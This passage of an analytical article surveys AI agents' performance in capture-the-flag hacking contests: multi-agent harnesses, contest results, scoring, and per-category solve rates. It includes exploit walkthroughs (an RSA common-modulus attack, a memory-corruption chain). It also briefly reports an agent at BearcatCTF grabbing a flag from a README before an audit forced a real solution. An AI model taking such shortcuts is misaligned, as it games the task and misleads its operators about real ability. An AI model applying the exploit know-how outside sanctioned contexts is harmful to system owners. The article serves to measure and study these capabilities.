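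He had come fifth in 2025 playing alone and estimates that he would have come about 75th in 2026 without AI, but this is one player's guess. He also claims that the top ten teams had automated the whole process, without explaining how he knows. The number of full clears is firmer evidence, and Shapira gives the same figure. A single pair of contests can't show exactly how much of the rise came from AI, but unlike in most year-on-year comparisons, a participant saw AI solve nearly all the challenges with an ordinary subscription and a one-line prompt.

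Include Security says that AI still can't solve most challenges on its own at the hardest contests, such as hxp and DEF CON.

### Several models racing on each challenge

The winning team, Veria Labs, published the code of its agent. Its main idea was to give the same challenge to several different models at once and take the first correct flag. According to Include Security, the team did this because the models had different strengths. GPT-5.4-mini, a small model, solved the easiest challenges quickly, while Claude Opus 4.6 at its highest effort setting was slow but reasoned most deeply. With both running, the team didn't need to judge in advance what kind of challenge it faced.

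Racing several agents on the same challenge saves time even when the models are equally good, because an agent's solving time varies between attempts. Suppose each attempt is equally likely to take 10 minutes or 50, for an average of 30. With two independent attempts, the chance that at least one is quick is three in four, so the average time to the first flag falls to 20 minutes. With four attempts, it falls to 12.5. Racing also uses more computing. If all the agents stop at the first flag, four attempts use an average of 50 minutes of model time in total, compared with 30 for a single attempt.

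Using different models helps further, because two copies of one model may share a weakness and fail on the same challenge however often they try, while another model may find what they miss.

The agents in a simple race don't share findings, so one can spend an hour looking for something that another found in the first few minutes. Veria Labs added a coordinator, another language model that follows all the agents and passes useful findings between them. When an agent seems stuck, the coordinator sends it a new prompt with whatever the others have discovered. 0ca did this by hand at NeuroGrid, but the coordinator can do it at any hour and for many challenges at once.

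Nobody has published a test of the same agent with and without the coordinator, so the coordinator's contribution to the win is unknown. Faster detection of new challenges or a larger budget might have been enough to win without it.

### Why full clears reward speed and money

Even dynamic scoring gives the same total to every team that solves everything, so the organisers had to rank the sixteen teams that did so by time. If the tie goes to the team that reached the final score first, the ranking depends on when each team submitted its last flag. A team can then gain only by starting sooner after each release, solving challenges faster and submitting flags without delay. Include Security describes the software that leading teams built to do this. It watches the contest website for new challenges, starts several agents on each one as soon as it appears, and submits any flag that turns up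 in their output. A player who switches between windows and copies flags by hand will lose minutes on every challenge. The Include Security player found that his simpler set-up could solve almost everything, but he still finished far outside the top ten.

Each of these improvements costs money, because more attempts per challenge mean more model usage, the best models cost more than the small ones, and many parallel agents need more computers. A team could fairly easily spend the $1,500 first prize on models. Skill still matters, since someone has to build the system, but most of that work happens before the contest starts. *The CTF scene is dead* (2026), an essay by a player whose team won Australia's largest CTF several times, argues that an open scoreboard no longer cleanly measures human skill. That seems right for a contest like BSidesSF, where the tied teams differed mainly in how fast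 they submitted their flags.

### An unattended run at BearcatCTF

By early 2026, an agent could also place well without a large budget or any human help, if its developers' account is accurate. BearcatCTF is a student-run contest in Cincinnati for all skill levels. CTFtime lists 362 teams for the 24-hour event on 21–22 February. Qiushi's *24 Hours, 40 Challenges* describes a system that solved 40 of the 44 challenges and came 20th without human intervention.

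The system came from a project called Claw-Stack and divided the work among three agents. The first, which used Claude Opus, read the list of challenges, estimated their difficulty, assigned them and decided when to give up. The second, which used Claude Sonnet, solved them. The third, which used the smaller Claude Haiku, recorded the main techniques from each solved challenge in a shared file and sent the solving agent the relevant notes when a new challenge came up. This passed findings from one challenge to the next, whereas Veria Labs' coordinator shared them between agents working on the same challenge.

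Qiushi credits the notes with much of the later progress and says that the agent solved the eighth cryptography challenge much faster than the first, although they were similarly difficult. One pair of challenges is very weak evidence that the notes helped that much. Choosing what to skip may have helped more. Around the sixteenth hour, the agent in charge set aside two stalled binary exploitation challenges and moved on to open-source intelligence challenges it hadn't started, which went quickly.

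The developers also added a check for shortcuts. If the system found a flag in under three minutes, an automatic audit reviewed the session before the flag was submitted. In one binary exploitation challenge, the solving agent had read the flag in a README file. The audit rejected the solution and made the agent attack the service properly. The contest would presumably have accepted the flag anyway, so the rule may have slowed the team down a little, but it makes the count of 40 more credible as a measure of hacking ability.

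All four unsolved challenges required close analysis of images, such as repairing a damaged QR code or reading low-resolution characters. The system detected this pattern after about fifteen hours and marked the challenges for human review, but no human was available. A person might have solved some of them in a few minutes.

The placing is the developers' own claim, and their accounts differ on some details. Claw-Stack's *BearcatCTF 2026 Case Study* (2026) says the 40 solves took 48 hours, twice the length that Qiushi and CTFtime give. Nobody knows how many of the nineteen teams above it also used agents. The contest had no separate division for AI, so the system may have lost mainly to better agents, unlike CAI when it came 20th at AI vs. Humans.

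### How much human direction helps

Claw-Stack's unsolved images raise the question of whether a person and an agent do better together than an agent alone. Students and researchers at CSAW collected some data on this in a 2025 contest for language models. *AI In Cybersecurity Education* (Xi, Shao and colleagues, 2026) compares teams that worked on the same 16 challenges over ten days. Each team chose how much to automate and had to submit conversation logs or agent records showing how it found each flag.

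| How the team worked | Teams | Average solved, of 16 | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| People directed a model throughout | 17 | 2.7 | 1 to 8 |
| Autonomous agent | 2 | 5.5 | 5 to 6 |
| Mixture of the two | 3 | 7.7 | 5 to 9 |

The mixed approach did best, which is consistent with the idea that people are most useful when they let an agent do the routine work and step in where it gets stuck, but five teams are too few to establish this. Xi and colleagues also acknowledge that teams that can build an agent probably know more about programming and security than teams that chat with a model. The best of the 17 teams that directed a model by hand solved eight challenges, more than either autonomous agent.

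The table leaves out 16 of the 38 teams that took part because they had no valid solve. These would include any agent that ran for ten days and found nothing, so the averages are too high and the number of failed agents is unknown. The contest also had no group working without AI, so it can't show how these teams compare with unaided people.

The low scores contrast with those at BSidesSF. The best team solved only nine of the 16 challenges, and nobody solved three of the five binary exploitation challenges. The organisers disqualified flags without a traceable solution and banned public write-ups, and most entrants were students with no special security training. Access to a language model didn't make an ordinary team competitive in 2025, regardless of what the best agents could do.

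### Agents in company teams

Hack The Box's Global Cyber Skills Benchmark is an annual contest for corporate teams of up to 30 people. The 2026 event, called Project Nightfall, ran from 15 to 20 May and had challenges rated from very easy to "insane". Under the rules, players could use AI to summarise code, suggest ideas or write scripts, but a person had to lead the work at every step. The rules excluded autonomous and semi-autonomous solving, and the organisers reserved the right to look for suspicious timing and to ask prize candidates to explain their solutions.

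Hack The Box's *The AI-Accelerated Cyber Team* reports that 54 teams still registered a total of 93 accounts as agents. These accounts were much more common among the strongest teams. Of the top 25 teams, 17 had at least one, compared with 16 of the 75 teams ranked 26th to 100th.

As Hack The Box itself says, this association doesn't prove that agents caused the high finishes. A large company with experienced hackers is more likely to have the time, money and interest to set up an agent, and it would probably have finished near the top without one. Having an agent account is also a poor measure of use, since only 46 of the 93 were active. Agent accounts made up 2.7% of registered accounts but submitted 4.2% of all flags and earned 4.6% of the points. That is about one and a half times as many flags per account as the average, which is too little to explain a lead on its own. But people could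 also use AI from their personal accounts, so AI's full contribution was probably larger than 4.2%.

The results also changed across the three years of the contest.

| Event | Median time of a solve after the start | Teams that solved everything |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 26.1 hours | 2 |
| 2025 | 16.3 hours | 3 |
| 2026 | 13.8 hours | 15 |

About four-fifths of the fall in the median came between 2024 and 2025. The 2025 event was in May, before the improvement in agents that made BSidesSF so different, so late-2025 agents can't explain most of the drop. Earlier chatbots, better preparation and more familiarity with the platform may have contributed. The rise in full clears fits the timing of the newer agents much better, because almost all of it came between 2025 and 2026. But Hack The Box changed the number and mix of challenges over the period, and a different set of teams took part each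 year.

The median, the time by which teams had submitted half of the contest's correct flags, is an especially awkward measure of skill. It falls if more beginners enter, solve two easy challenges on the first evening and leave, even though nobody has become faster. When AI helps teams improve enough to solve hard challenges on the fourth day that they would once have abandoned, the median rises. Hack The Box calls the challenge mix "comparable" next to its chart but says in the note below that the mix changed. Pogorelec (2026), in *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team*, sensibly concludes that the figures show when useful work happened but can't show how skilled anyone became.

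To isolate the effect of agents, Hack The Box would need to give agents to randomly chosen teams, or at least compare similar teams with and without agents on the same challenges. NeuroGrid came closer because it had separate groups, but teams chose which group to join.

Hack The Box discusses NeuroGrid and Project Nightfall in the same document, and some coverage has merged them. *Top security teams use AI agents, says Hack The Box* (Woollacott, 2026) reports alongside the 2026 figures that the best human team solved 36 challenges and the best AI team solved 32, without mentioning that this result came from NeuroGrid in November 2025. Project Nightfall had no human-only group to compare with AI teams, since its rules let every team use AI.

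## How do agents fare in the hardest contests?

Very few agents have played an expert contest on their own, and the known results are poor. Claude solved nothing at two such contests in April 2025, and an agent that competed without human help in July 2026 finished 18th of 21. Agents have done better on human teams, even solving challenges at the DEF CON final, but a scoreboard shows only the whole team's result.

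### Mayhem at DEF CON in 2016

Mayhem, a system from the company ForAllSecure that did not use a language model, was the first machine to play human teams at this level. It searched for weaknesses by feeding programs huge numbers of altered inputs and by calculating which input would reach a particular piece of code. In August 2016 it won DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge, in which seven machines attacked one another's programs and repaired their own. The win earned it a place in that year's DEF CON final, where it played 14 human teams and came last.

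The human final at DEF CON used the same simplified operating system as the machine contest, so the conditions suited Mayhem unusually well. But the 14 teams were among the best in the world. Mayhem didn't have to qualify against people, so its last place doesn't show how it would have done against ordinary teams.

### Claude's zero solves in April 2025

Claude made many attempts at PlaidCTF's challenges but solved none. About 70% of the teams also solved none, though some of them may never have tried. After this result, Anthropic expected little from Claude at the DEF CON qualifier a week later.

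A score of zero gives little information about how close an agent came, because an agent that stopped one step short of a flag would score the same as one that understood nothing. The two contests show only that Claude, with the tools it had, couldn't finish even the easiest challenge at an expert event.

### The DEF CON final of August 2025

Four months later, human teams used language models to solve parts of the DEF CON final itself. Wil Gibbs, who played in the event, describes a challenge that a model largely solved through a connection to a disassembler, a tool that turns a program's machine code into readable instructions. A person normally loads the program, tells the model what to look for and tests what it produces. This was clearly an AI-assisted team, even if the model did most of the analysis.

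The agents that Blue Water ran during its LiveCTF matches worked more independently. Gibbs credits them with solving two challenges, while SRLabs reports three. Blue Water has shared few details, but SRLabs' player inferred from the video streams that the team was running about ten agents in parallel, based on Devin, a commercial software-writing agent. Blue Water's player also worked by hand and presumably supplied the other solutions. The team won the LiveCTF tournament and came second in the final overall.

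The organisers design LiveCTF challenges so that a top player can finish in under an hour, while teams in the main contest may work on a single service for a day or more. Success in LiveCTF is therefore weak evidence about the main contest. Include Security reports that language models were a major help with two challenges at that DEF CON and weren't particularly useful for the rest. It doesn't identify the two, so they may overlap with those Gibbs and SRLabs describe.

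### hxp and the 2026 DEF CON qualifier

The evidence from hxp CTF, an expert contest run by a German team, is second-hand. Include Security says agents could apparently solve the December 2025 contest's cryptography challenges on their own, but it names no agent and gives no number of solves. Its account is therefore better evidence of what experienced players believed than of what any agent did.

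*DEF CON Quals 2026* (2026), by CloudLabs UFSCar, a group at a Brazilian university, is a team's much more detailed account of the next DEF CON qualifier, held on 22–24 May 2026. The joint national team of roughly 73 people came 28th of 686 with 20 solves. The rules allowed AI help as long as people led the work. The account covers two challenges, one the team failed during the contest and one it solved.

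The failed challenge, night-owl, was a 20-second radio recording from a fictional set of classroom clickers, the handsets that students use to answer quizzes. The team worked out how the signal jumped between frequencies and found 68 short tones. An agent then fitted the tones to a grid of 32 evenly spaced frequencies. Since five bits can take 32 values, the team wrongly assumed for a while that each tone stood for five bits, but the bits never turned into anything readable. The players then handed the search to agents, which tried ciphers, timing patterns and different ways of sorting the tones, without success.

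Another team later published a simpler solution. Each tone stood for one text character, and the tones for neighbouring characters were about 151 Hz apart, compared with 392 Hz in the agent's grid. Decoding all 68 tones and keeping only the lower-case letters and underscores gave the 24 characters inside the flag. CloudLabs had expected the signal to contain students' identities and answers, as a real clicker system's would. Its agents helped the team test wrong ideas faster, but neither they nor the people questioned that assumption. CloudLabs considers night-owl a poor challenge because its story led players to look for information that wasn't there.

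The team had more success with rfc1149a, which consisted of photographs of paper strips showing network packets. The challenge refers to an old joke standard for carrying internet traffic by pigeon. Players typed out the strips by hand and reassembled a visit to a website, but the part with the administrator's session cookie was missing. Anyone with that cookie could log in as the administrator and read the flag. The cookie was eight hexadecimal characters long, so there were 16⁸, or about 4.3 billion, possibilities. At 50 attempts a second, trying them all would take more than two and a half years.

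Henrique Marcomini, one of the players, noticed that the packet's checksum still held information about the missing characters. A checksum is a number the sender calculates from a packet's contents so that the receiver can detect errors. Because every other byte was known, the team could discard any cookie that gave the wrong checksum. In CloudLabs' later reconstruction, this cuts the list to 34,800 candidates, which would take under 12 minutes to try at the same rate.

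The missing part also contained the time of the message, and an error of one second would produce a different list. Marcomini and another player started with the wrong time. A third player asked an agent to infer the correct time from timestamps in the other packets, and the agent's answer led to the flag. CloudLabs couldn't repeat the final login after the contest, possibly because the cookie had expired.

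People had the main idea for rfc1149a and did hours of copying, while an agent supplied one inference the solution needed. The account doesn't describe how people and agents divided the work on the team's other 19 solves. It shows that agents could be useful at an expert contest in 2026, but not how many challenges they would have solved alone.

### KAIST's agent at Codegate

An autonomous agent competed alongside twenty human teams in the open division of Codegate's 2026 final, held in Seoul on 23–24 July, and was listed separately on the scoreboard. The Korean university KAIST and the Codegate Security Forum had developed the agent together, and it entered as a guest, ineligible for prizes. The contest lasted 24 hours and used dynamic scoring. Kim (김, 2026) reported from the venue for ZDNet Korea, in *KAIST AI해커 7위...수시로 순위 변경*, that the agent analysed challenges, planned and looked for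 weaknesses without human intervention.

The agent was 18th after one hour, with 750 points. By the fourth hour it had risen to seventh, and a member of the organisers' staff said it had briefly been higher. But the organisers had warned that morning that early positions meant little, because many teams had solved challenges and were holding back the flags while they checked their work. Infobahn, which led after half an hour, had fallen to fourth by the time the agent was seventh.

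The agent finished 18th in the open division, according to Kim's *'코드게이트 2026' 성료...일본팀 일반부 우승* (2026). It also came second in the junior division, where 20 finalists under the age of 19 competed individually for 12 hours. The gap is what one would expect from an agent that can beat most talented teenagers working alone but not teams of established experts. Kim's reports don't give the number of challenges solved in either division, so they don't show whether the agent missed most of the open division's challenges or only a few.

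Yoo (유, 2026), in *해킹대회 첫 출전한 'AI해커' 성적표 18위···사람 넘기엔 아직*, reports the view that AI still falls short of human strategy and judgement on complex problems. The agent's 18th place is consistent with that view but doesn't establish it. The article also credits the winning performance to combining several AI models. If the leading teams were using AI too, the contest doesn't show how the agent would have done against people working unaided.

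The agent skipped the qualifying round, as the machine at DEF CON in 2016 had. Codegate's online qualifier had 3,333 entrants and only the best teams reached the final, so the few teams that finished below the agent were presumably strong. Most of the qualifying field might have done worse than the agent's eighteenth place, even though that was near the bottom of the final scoreboard.

### What makes an elite challenge hard

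Agents do best on problems that resemble ones with published solutions. Include Security notes that an easy challenge is often a small variation on something a model has already seen. Members of Organizers, a semi-retired top team, told the firm that the most obviously difficult challenges for AI are "guessy" ones, for which there is little training data. People don't usually enjoy these challenges, as CloudLabs' complaints about night-owl suggest. The players also said that challenges about breaking symmetric ciphers, which use the same key to encrypt and decrypt, remain harder for AI than some other categories because fewer people have published solutions to them.

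Another difficulty is poorly documented software. A player may have to read a lot of code to learn how one obscure component behaves, and the players from Organizers said that models struggle even more when the documentation contradicts the code. A model that relies on the documentation will build its attack on a false description, and when the attack fails, it may look for the mistake in its own script.

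The size of the targets adds to the problem. Include Security describes a typical capture-the-flag target as a single program, a website with fewer than ten pages, or an encryption scheme of about 200 lines. At the 2025 DEF CON final, one three-megabyte program contained more than ten challenges. The organisers had removed the labels that normally identify a program's functions, so teams first had to work out what each part did.

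Hard challenges also tend to require several findings that are useless on their own. A single bug in modern software often isn't enough to take control of it, so a player must combine bugs or exploit one bug in several ways. Jukebooox, a challenge from the same final, had a stage of this kind. Teams uploaded songs to a simulated jukebox, and a simulated laptop recorded them on a simulated hard disk. SRLabs describes an attack with four main steps:

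1. The attacker plays a sound that makes the disk fail to write at least 16 times. The program then releases the memory that describes the disk but continues to use it.
2. The attacker uploads another song, whose data lands in the released memory. This lets the attacker choose which code the program will run next.
3. The program's standard library sits at a random address, so the attacker must find it. Asking for the laptop's recording makes the program mistake leftover addresses for parts of the disk and send back some of the library's memory.
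4. The attacker calculates where the library keeps a function for running commands, joins fragments of existing code to call it and reads the rival team's flag.

The last three steps use techniques that specialists know well, but the first depends on a much more obscure fact. Researchers showed in 2018 that certain sounds can set off the sensors that protect real hard disks from shocks, which stops the disk working. SRLabs' team spotted the memory bug fairly quickly but couldn't trigger it until it used a sound file captured from another team. The player wondered afterwards whether any team had fully understood the mechanism, or whether some had tried sounds until one worked.

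A challenge like this is also hard for nearly all people, so an agent's failure would not reveal a weakness specific to AI. SRLabs doesn't report whether any team gave Jukebooox to an agent. An agent seems most likely to get stuck on the sound in the first step, because the code shows that write errors are necessary but gives no obvious reason to think of a paper about acoustics. Without that knowledge, an agent could still get past this step by generating thousands of sounds and counting the errors, a kind of search that software does easily.

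What counts as a hard challenge is also changing. According to players from Organizers, writing a good challenge now means predicting what the next leading model will be able to do. If organisers keep only challenges that current models fail, agents may keep solving a small share of each new contest even as they improve. Their results at expert events would then understate their progress. Running new agents on challenges from earlier finals that have no public solutions would be a fairer measure.

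### How a few unsolved challenges decide the winner

Include Security says that the challenges AI can't solve still decide the top places at expert contests under dynamic scoring. Suppose a contest has 20 challenges, each worth 500 points at first and falling to 100 after 20 solves under CTFd's formula. If agents can solve 16 of the challenges and more than 20 teams run agents, those 16 drop to 100 points each. Every team with an agent then gets 1,600 points from them, and none gains an advantage over the others.

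The other four challenges keep nearly all their value. One solved by three teams is still worth 491 points. A team whose players solve two such challenges adds 982 points and finishes with 2,582. Those two, a tenth of the contest, provide 38% of the team's points and its entire lead over teams that relied on agents alone.

A single late solve can also change the result, as it did at UMDCTF, a 48-hour contest run by a student club at the University of Maryland in April 2026. ZDNet Korea's *국내 해커 53명 구성 '독도'팀 결성 세계 대회 2위* (2026) reports that D0kdo, a team of 53 people, led the open division until near the end. Team H4C then took first place by solving a binary exploitation challenge that no other team had solved. D0kdo put all its members on other unsolved challenges to regain the lead but solved none. The article isn't about AI, but the scoring works the same way whether people or agents earn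 the easier points.

An agent's placing is therefore a poor guide to how much of a contest it can do. In the invented example, an agent alone would solve 80% of the challenges and still finish behind every team that had the same agent and a player who could solve at least one more challenge. KAIST's agent could have been in roughly that position at Codegate, or it could have solved very little. Similarly, when a human team wins an expert contest, agents may have done most of its work. The effect disappears once agents can solve nearly everything, as at BSidesSF in 2026.

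### Attack-defence contests

There is even less evidence about attack-defence contests, because agents have rarely competed in them as separate teams. Mayhem did in 2016, but it worked very differently from today's agents. Claude's placings in the two collegiate defence competitions are the nearest equivalent for a language model, but those events tested only defence.

The DEF CON final of 7–9 August 2026 could have provided better evidence, since its organisers placed no limits on AI use. Lee (이), reporting for the Korean news agency Newspim, says that twelve teams reached the final and that the Korean teams 0x4b52 and SuperDiceCodeLovers came second and third. Lee focuses on the six Korean finalists and does not describe how their agents performed. All twelve teams could run agents, so the ranking compares combinations of people and software. The second-placed team included members of KAIST's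 hacking lab, but there is no indication that the university's Codegate agent contributed to its result.

Even a detailed scoreboard would be hard to interpret, because an attack-defence team can score without finding a bug. Teams record the traffic that reaches their own services and can replay a rival's attack against everyone else. SRLabs' team did this in the first stage of Jukebooox, when none of its members knew enough about audio modulation to write an attack quickly. An agent good at recognizing and copying attacks could collect many flags this way without solving any of the challenges itself.

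When defending at DEF CON, every team can see and copy the others' repairs, and some teams hide backdoors in theirs to catch copiers. An agent that carelessly installs a rival's repair might open its own service to attack, while a cautious agent might leave a service unrepaired for hours or lose points by breaking it with a bad repair. Human teams face these risks too, and no published result shows whether current agents handle them better or worse.

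## Which types of challenge do agents solve readily?

Agents do best on challenges that come entirely as files, where they can test each idea with a short script and see at once whether it worked. Many cryptography challenges and some forensics challenges are like this. Agents have had more trouble with reverse engineering and binary exploitation, although this was much less true by 2026. Rankings of the categories differ between studies, partly because a challenge's difficulty often matters more than its category.

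### The university contest

The best direct comparison between agents and people is a contest that Tang and colleagues, from William & Mary and IBM, held on campus. Its 17 challenges were worth 7,700 points in total: nine easy ones at 300 each, six medium at 500 and two hard at 1,000. The organisers considered most of them slightly harder than CSAW's, with one or two near the level of picoCTF and two or three near that of DEF CON. The challenges covered cryptography, forensics, reverse engineering, web and "other" (a mixture of open-source intelligence, coding and hardware), but not binary exploitation.

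Four agents each ran with three Claude models, for a total of 12 configurations. The scores below are based on the number of challenges each configuration solved at each level.

| Agent | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.1 | Claude Haiku 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial security assistant | 4,900 | 4,300 | 1,100 |
| Claude Code | 4,600 | 3,500 | 1,100 |
| New York University's agent | 3,000 | 1,400 | 1,100 |
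| Cybench agent | 900 | 600 | 300 |

The top three agent scores were enough for second, third (tied with one human team) and fifth place among the human teams. The paper's text gives the New York University agent's best score as 4,300 points, but the tables support only 3,000. The top run cost $96.32 in model usage, or $95.32 according to another passage.

Many of the human players had AI help too. Of the 95 participants, 41 joined the study and received access to CTFriend, a chat assistant that offered the same three Claude models. The researchers collected 2,299 messages from 38 of these players' conversations. The most common approach was to paste in the whole challenge and ask for a solution. The human scoreboard therefore partly measures what these models could do when a person typed the prompts and ran the commands.

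The competitors were also fairly inexperienced, since 17 of the 41 study participants had never played in a CTF before. The agents had some advantages, such as repeated attempts at each challenge. For Claude Code, the researchers also tried six versions of the prompt and reported the best. Second place here is a good result but not comparable to second place at an expert contest.

### The results by category

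The table below pools the results of all 12 configurations and shows the gap between the best and weakest. The human column gives the average share of teams that solved each challenge and appears to cover 43 teams.

| Category | All 12 configurations | Best (commercial assistant, Sonnet 4.5) | Weakest (Cybench agent, Haiku 3.5) | Human teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptography | 18 of 36 (50%) | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 47% |
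| Forensics | 21 of 48 (44%) | 3 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 33% |
| Other | 17 of 60 (28%) | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 17% |
| Web | 5 of 24 (21%) | 2 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 7% |
| Reverse engineering | 6 of 36 (17%) | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 20% |

The average configuration did better than the average human team in every category except reverse engineering. But the agents' lead in cryptography and their deficit in reverse engineering are both only 3.5 percentage points, little more than the effect of one extra solve by one configuration. The paper gives some much larger differences, but the 55.62-point lead it gives agents in "other" is the sum of the differences on five challenges. The average difference is 11 points, and the agents' lead could not have exceeded their own average of 28% in that category.

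The human results are another reason for caution about the order of the categories. Like the agents, human teams did best in cryptography and second best in forensics, so the challenges in those two categories may simply have been easier. The AI assistant could also have contributed to the similar results by giving the human teams some of the agents' strengths.

One forensics challenge accounts for 12 of the agents' 21 forensics solves. Every agent configuration solved it, as did 86% of human teams. On the other three forensics challenges, the agents' solve rate was 25%, half their rate in cryptography.

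Cryptography challenges varied in difficulty for agents. Only four of the 12 agent configurations solved one challenge, compared with about 63% of human teams. Nine configurations solved another, compared with about half the human teams. The three that failed it all used the Cybench agent, which solved no cryptography challenge with any model. Excluding that agent raises the pooled solve rate in cryptography from 50% to 67%.

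The best configuration solved 12 of the 17 challenges, including every one that any other configuration solved. Three of the five it missed were solved by no human team, and the other two by only one team each. General difficulty therefore predicted the strongest agent's failures better than category did. Most of the apparent differences between categories come from the weaker configurations.

### Why cryptography suits agents

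A typical cryptography challenge gives the player the source code and output of a flawed encryption program. The player must find the flaw and write a program that exploits it. *AICrypto* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes an example from BlueHens CTF 2023 that uses RSA, a common encryption method. RSA represents the message as a number, m, raises it to a power and keeps the remainder after dividing by a large public number, n.

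In this challenge, the program encrypts the same message twice with the same n, using the powers 71 and 101. The player receives both results, each about 300 digits long:

c₁ = m⁷¹ mod n

c₂ = m¹⁰¹ mod n

Normally an attacker would have to split n into its two prime factors, which is impractical at this size. But 71 and 101 have no common factor, so the player can find multiples of them that differ by exactly one. Here, 37 × 71 = 2,627 and 26 × 101 = 2,626. Raising c₁ to the 37th power gives m²⁶²⁷, and raising c₂ to the 26th gives m²⁶²⁶. Dividing the first by the second, using the version of division that works with remainders, leaves m:

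c₁³⁷ × c₂⁻²⁶ mod n = m

OpenAI's o3 identified this flaw from the source code and wrote a script that recovered the flag. The agent needed only the two files and could rerun its script any number of times. Its output was easy to check, because a mistake in the method would have produced gibberish instead of readable text in the flag's usual format.

The script also avoids the mistakes that language models make in exact arithmetic. On a multiple-choice question where it couldn't run code, GPT-4.1 calculated the remainder of 44² divided by 187 as 65 instead of 66. A single error like this would ruin an RSA attack, but a program does the calculation correctly however long the numbers are.

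The time and cost of the university runs fit this explanation. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 solved all three cryptography challenges, averaging three minutes and 29 cents each. It solved two of the three reverse engineering challenges, where the average challenge took 19 minutes and cost $4.49. The failed challenge probably raised the reverse engineering averages, but the gap between the two categories is large.

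Forensics challenges are often similar. Tang and colleagues say that many of theirs involved extracting and converting evidence from items such as corrupted files, which takes a simple sequence of tools. Once an agent has a procedure that works, it can repeat it much faster than a person. This doesn't apply to every forensics challenge. The four challenges that Claw-Stack's agents missed at BearcatCTF all required close analysis of images, and at NeuroGrid, AI teams had their smallest advantage in forensics.

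### Knowing an attack and choosing it

Agents do much worse at cryptography when the right attack isn't obvious. Wang and colleagues tested 17 models on 150 cryptography challenges, mostly from 2023 or later, from contests including PlaidCTF and DiceCTF. Each model had three attempts of up to 100 actions. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 56.0% of the challenges and o3, at its high-effort setting, 54.0%. Only two other models reached 35%. Human experts averaged 81.2% on a subset of 100 challenges, so their 25-point lead over Gemini 2.5 Pro is approximate.

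The models did well on familiar flaws such as the one in the RSA example and poorly on challenges that involve lattices. A lattice is a regular grid of points, usually in many dimensions. To use one in an attack, the player has to turn the encryption problem into a grid in which the secret corresponds to an unusually short distance, then run a standard program to look for that distance. A model can run the program easily, but it has to design the grid itself. If the grid is badly designed, the program still returns an answer, but the answer doesn't contain the secret and gives little indication of what to change.

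The experts who examined failed attempts found that models tended to apply familiar attacks mechanically instead of analysing the problem. Ji, Wu and colleagues (2025) had found something similar with older models in *Measuring and Augmenting Large Language Models for Solving Capture-the-Flag Challenges*. They extracted 1,996 pieces of technical knowledge from published CTF solutions. For each, they wrote a multiple-choice question and an open-ended one that described a situation and required the model to name the technique. The five models, which included GPT-4o and Llama 3, did well on the multiple-choice questions and poorly on the open-ended ones. They had learned most of the techniques but often couldn't identify which one a challenge needed.

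Source code makes it easier to choose an attack in a cryptography challenge. In the RSA example, the code shows that the program used the same modulus n twice, which points strongly to the right attack. A web challenge may give the player only an address, and a compiled program may contain no readable clues.

Ji and colleagues used their findings to build CTFAgent, which looks up relevant techniques when the model searches for a weakness and again when it tries to exploit one. They also gave it an interactive command line and better tools. On InterCode-CTF, these changes raised the number of challenges solved from 39 to 73 out of 100, and switching to OpenAI's o1 model added 11 more. At picoCTF 2024, CTFAgent ranked in the top 23.6% of nearly 7,000 teams, while New York University's older agent ranked in the top 47.2%.

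Both agents therefore beat more than half the field in an easy contest, and better tools and reference material appear to have raised CTFAgent's ranking considerably. A year later, the informal Claude entry described earlier placed in the top 4.5% of picoCTF teams that solved at least one challenge, without any such reference material. The two contests had different challenges and entrants, so this is only a rough sign of progress. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) lists a CTFAgent at the 88th percentile at picoCTF, but this is probably another system with the same name.

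### Reverse engineering and binary exploitation

Reverse engineering challenges often come without source code, so the agent may need to run the program and inspect its memory as well as read its machine code. An early misunderstanding can go unnoticed for a long time. For example, an agent that mistakes a decoy password check for the real one may take many steps that look reasonable but can't solve the challenge. Tang and colleagues attribute the agents' low solve rate to the complicated tools and long chains of reasoning these challenges require. But human teams solved only 20% of the same challenges, so the contest is weak evidence that they are especially hard for agents.

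In binary exploitation, the player must also make the attack work. Suppose a program reserves 64 bytes for a user's name, and the address it will jump to next is stored 72 bytes from the start of that space. To take control, the player must send exactly 72 bytes of filler followed by the address of some useful code. If the player sends 71 bytes of filler or gets the address wrong, the program will probably crash. The two mistakes may look identical from outside, but the player could quickly tell them apart with a debugger, a tool that pauses a program and shows its memory.

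The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), a safety evaluation, gave Code World Model and three other open models ten attempts at each of 12 private hacking challenges, of which five were easy, five medium and two hard. No model solved more than two, and all the solved challenges were easy. According to the report, the models struggled to manage sequences of steps, used debugging tools too little, guessed too much and failed to invent techniques beyond the well-documented ones. The leading commercial models, which were not tested, may have done much better, so the report's conclusion that "current frontier LLMs" struggle with such tasks is too broad.

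*The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions* (2026) reports that language models solved almost all the binary exploitation challenges in that year's DiceCTF qualifier, a live contest known for being especially hard in this category. The exception was a difficult challenge about the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. The paper describes current models as reliable on most standard memory attacks and unexpectedly good at attacking web browsers, which is among the hardest things human players attempt.

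This account is based on the author's experience, not a controlled test, and it doesn't separate what the models did alone from what players did with their help. But the author specialised in binary exploitation and reverse engineering, and had expected AI to take longest to solve challenges in these categories. Include Security's player similarly reported that AI had made tough binary exploitation challenges solvable at BSidesSF.

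The paper suggests that a category that is hard for people might not stay hard for models, because difficult subjects attract more research, and published research becomes training data. A browser attack may take a person years to learn, but specialists have written about the techniques in detail. This fits the view of players from Organizers that AI has most trouble with guessing games, which few people write about. If this is right, the amount of published material on a subject may be a better guide to what agents can solve than how hard people find it.

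### Web challenges and the choice of harness

The pooled solve rate for web challenges is misleading because results varied by agent. The 12 configurations in the university contest solved only 5 of 24 attempts, but New York University's agent and the Cybench agent accounted for 12 of the 19 failures. Claude Code and the commercial assistant, which could work with a website more flexibly, solved three of four with Sonnet 4.5.

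Other tests of web challenges produced higher scores. SC Media's *AI agents solve 9 of 10 web security CTF challenges* describes a study by the security companies Irregular and Wiz, which tested Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro with standard security tools. The challenges were modelled on real incidents and included exposed secrets and logins that could be bypassed. *Autonomous LLM Agents & CTFs* (Bouchari, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 30 web challenges covering 14 types of weakness. Claude Code solved 19, about as many as the researchers' purpose-built agents.

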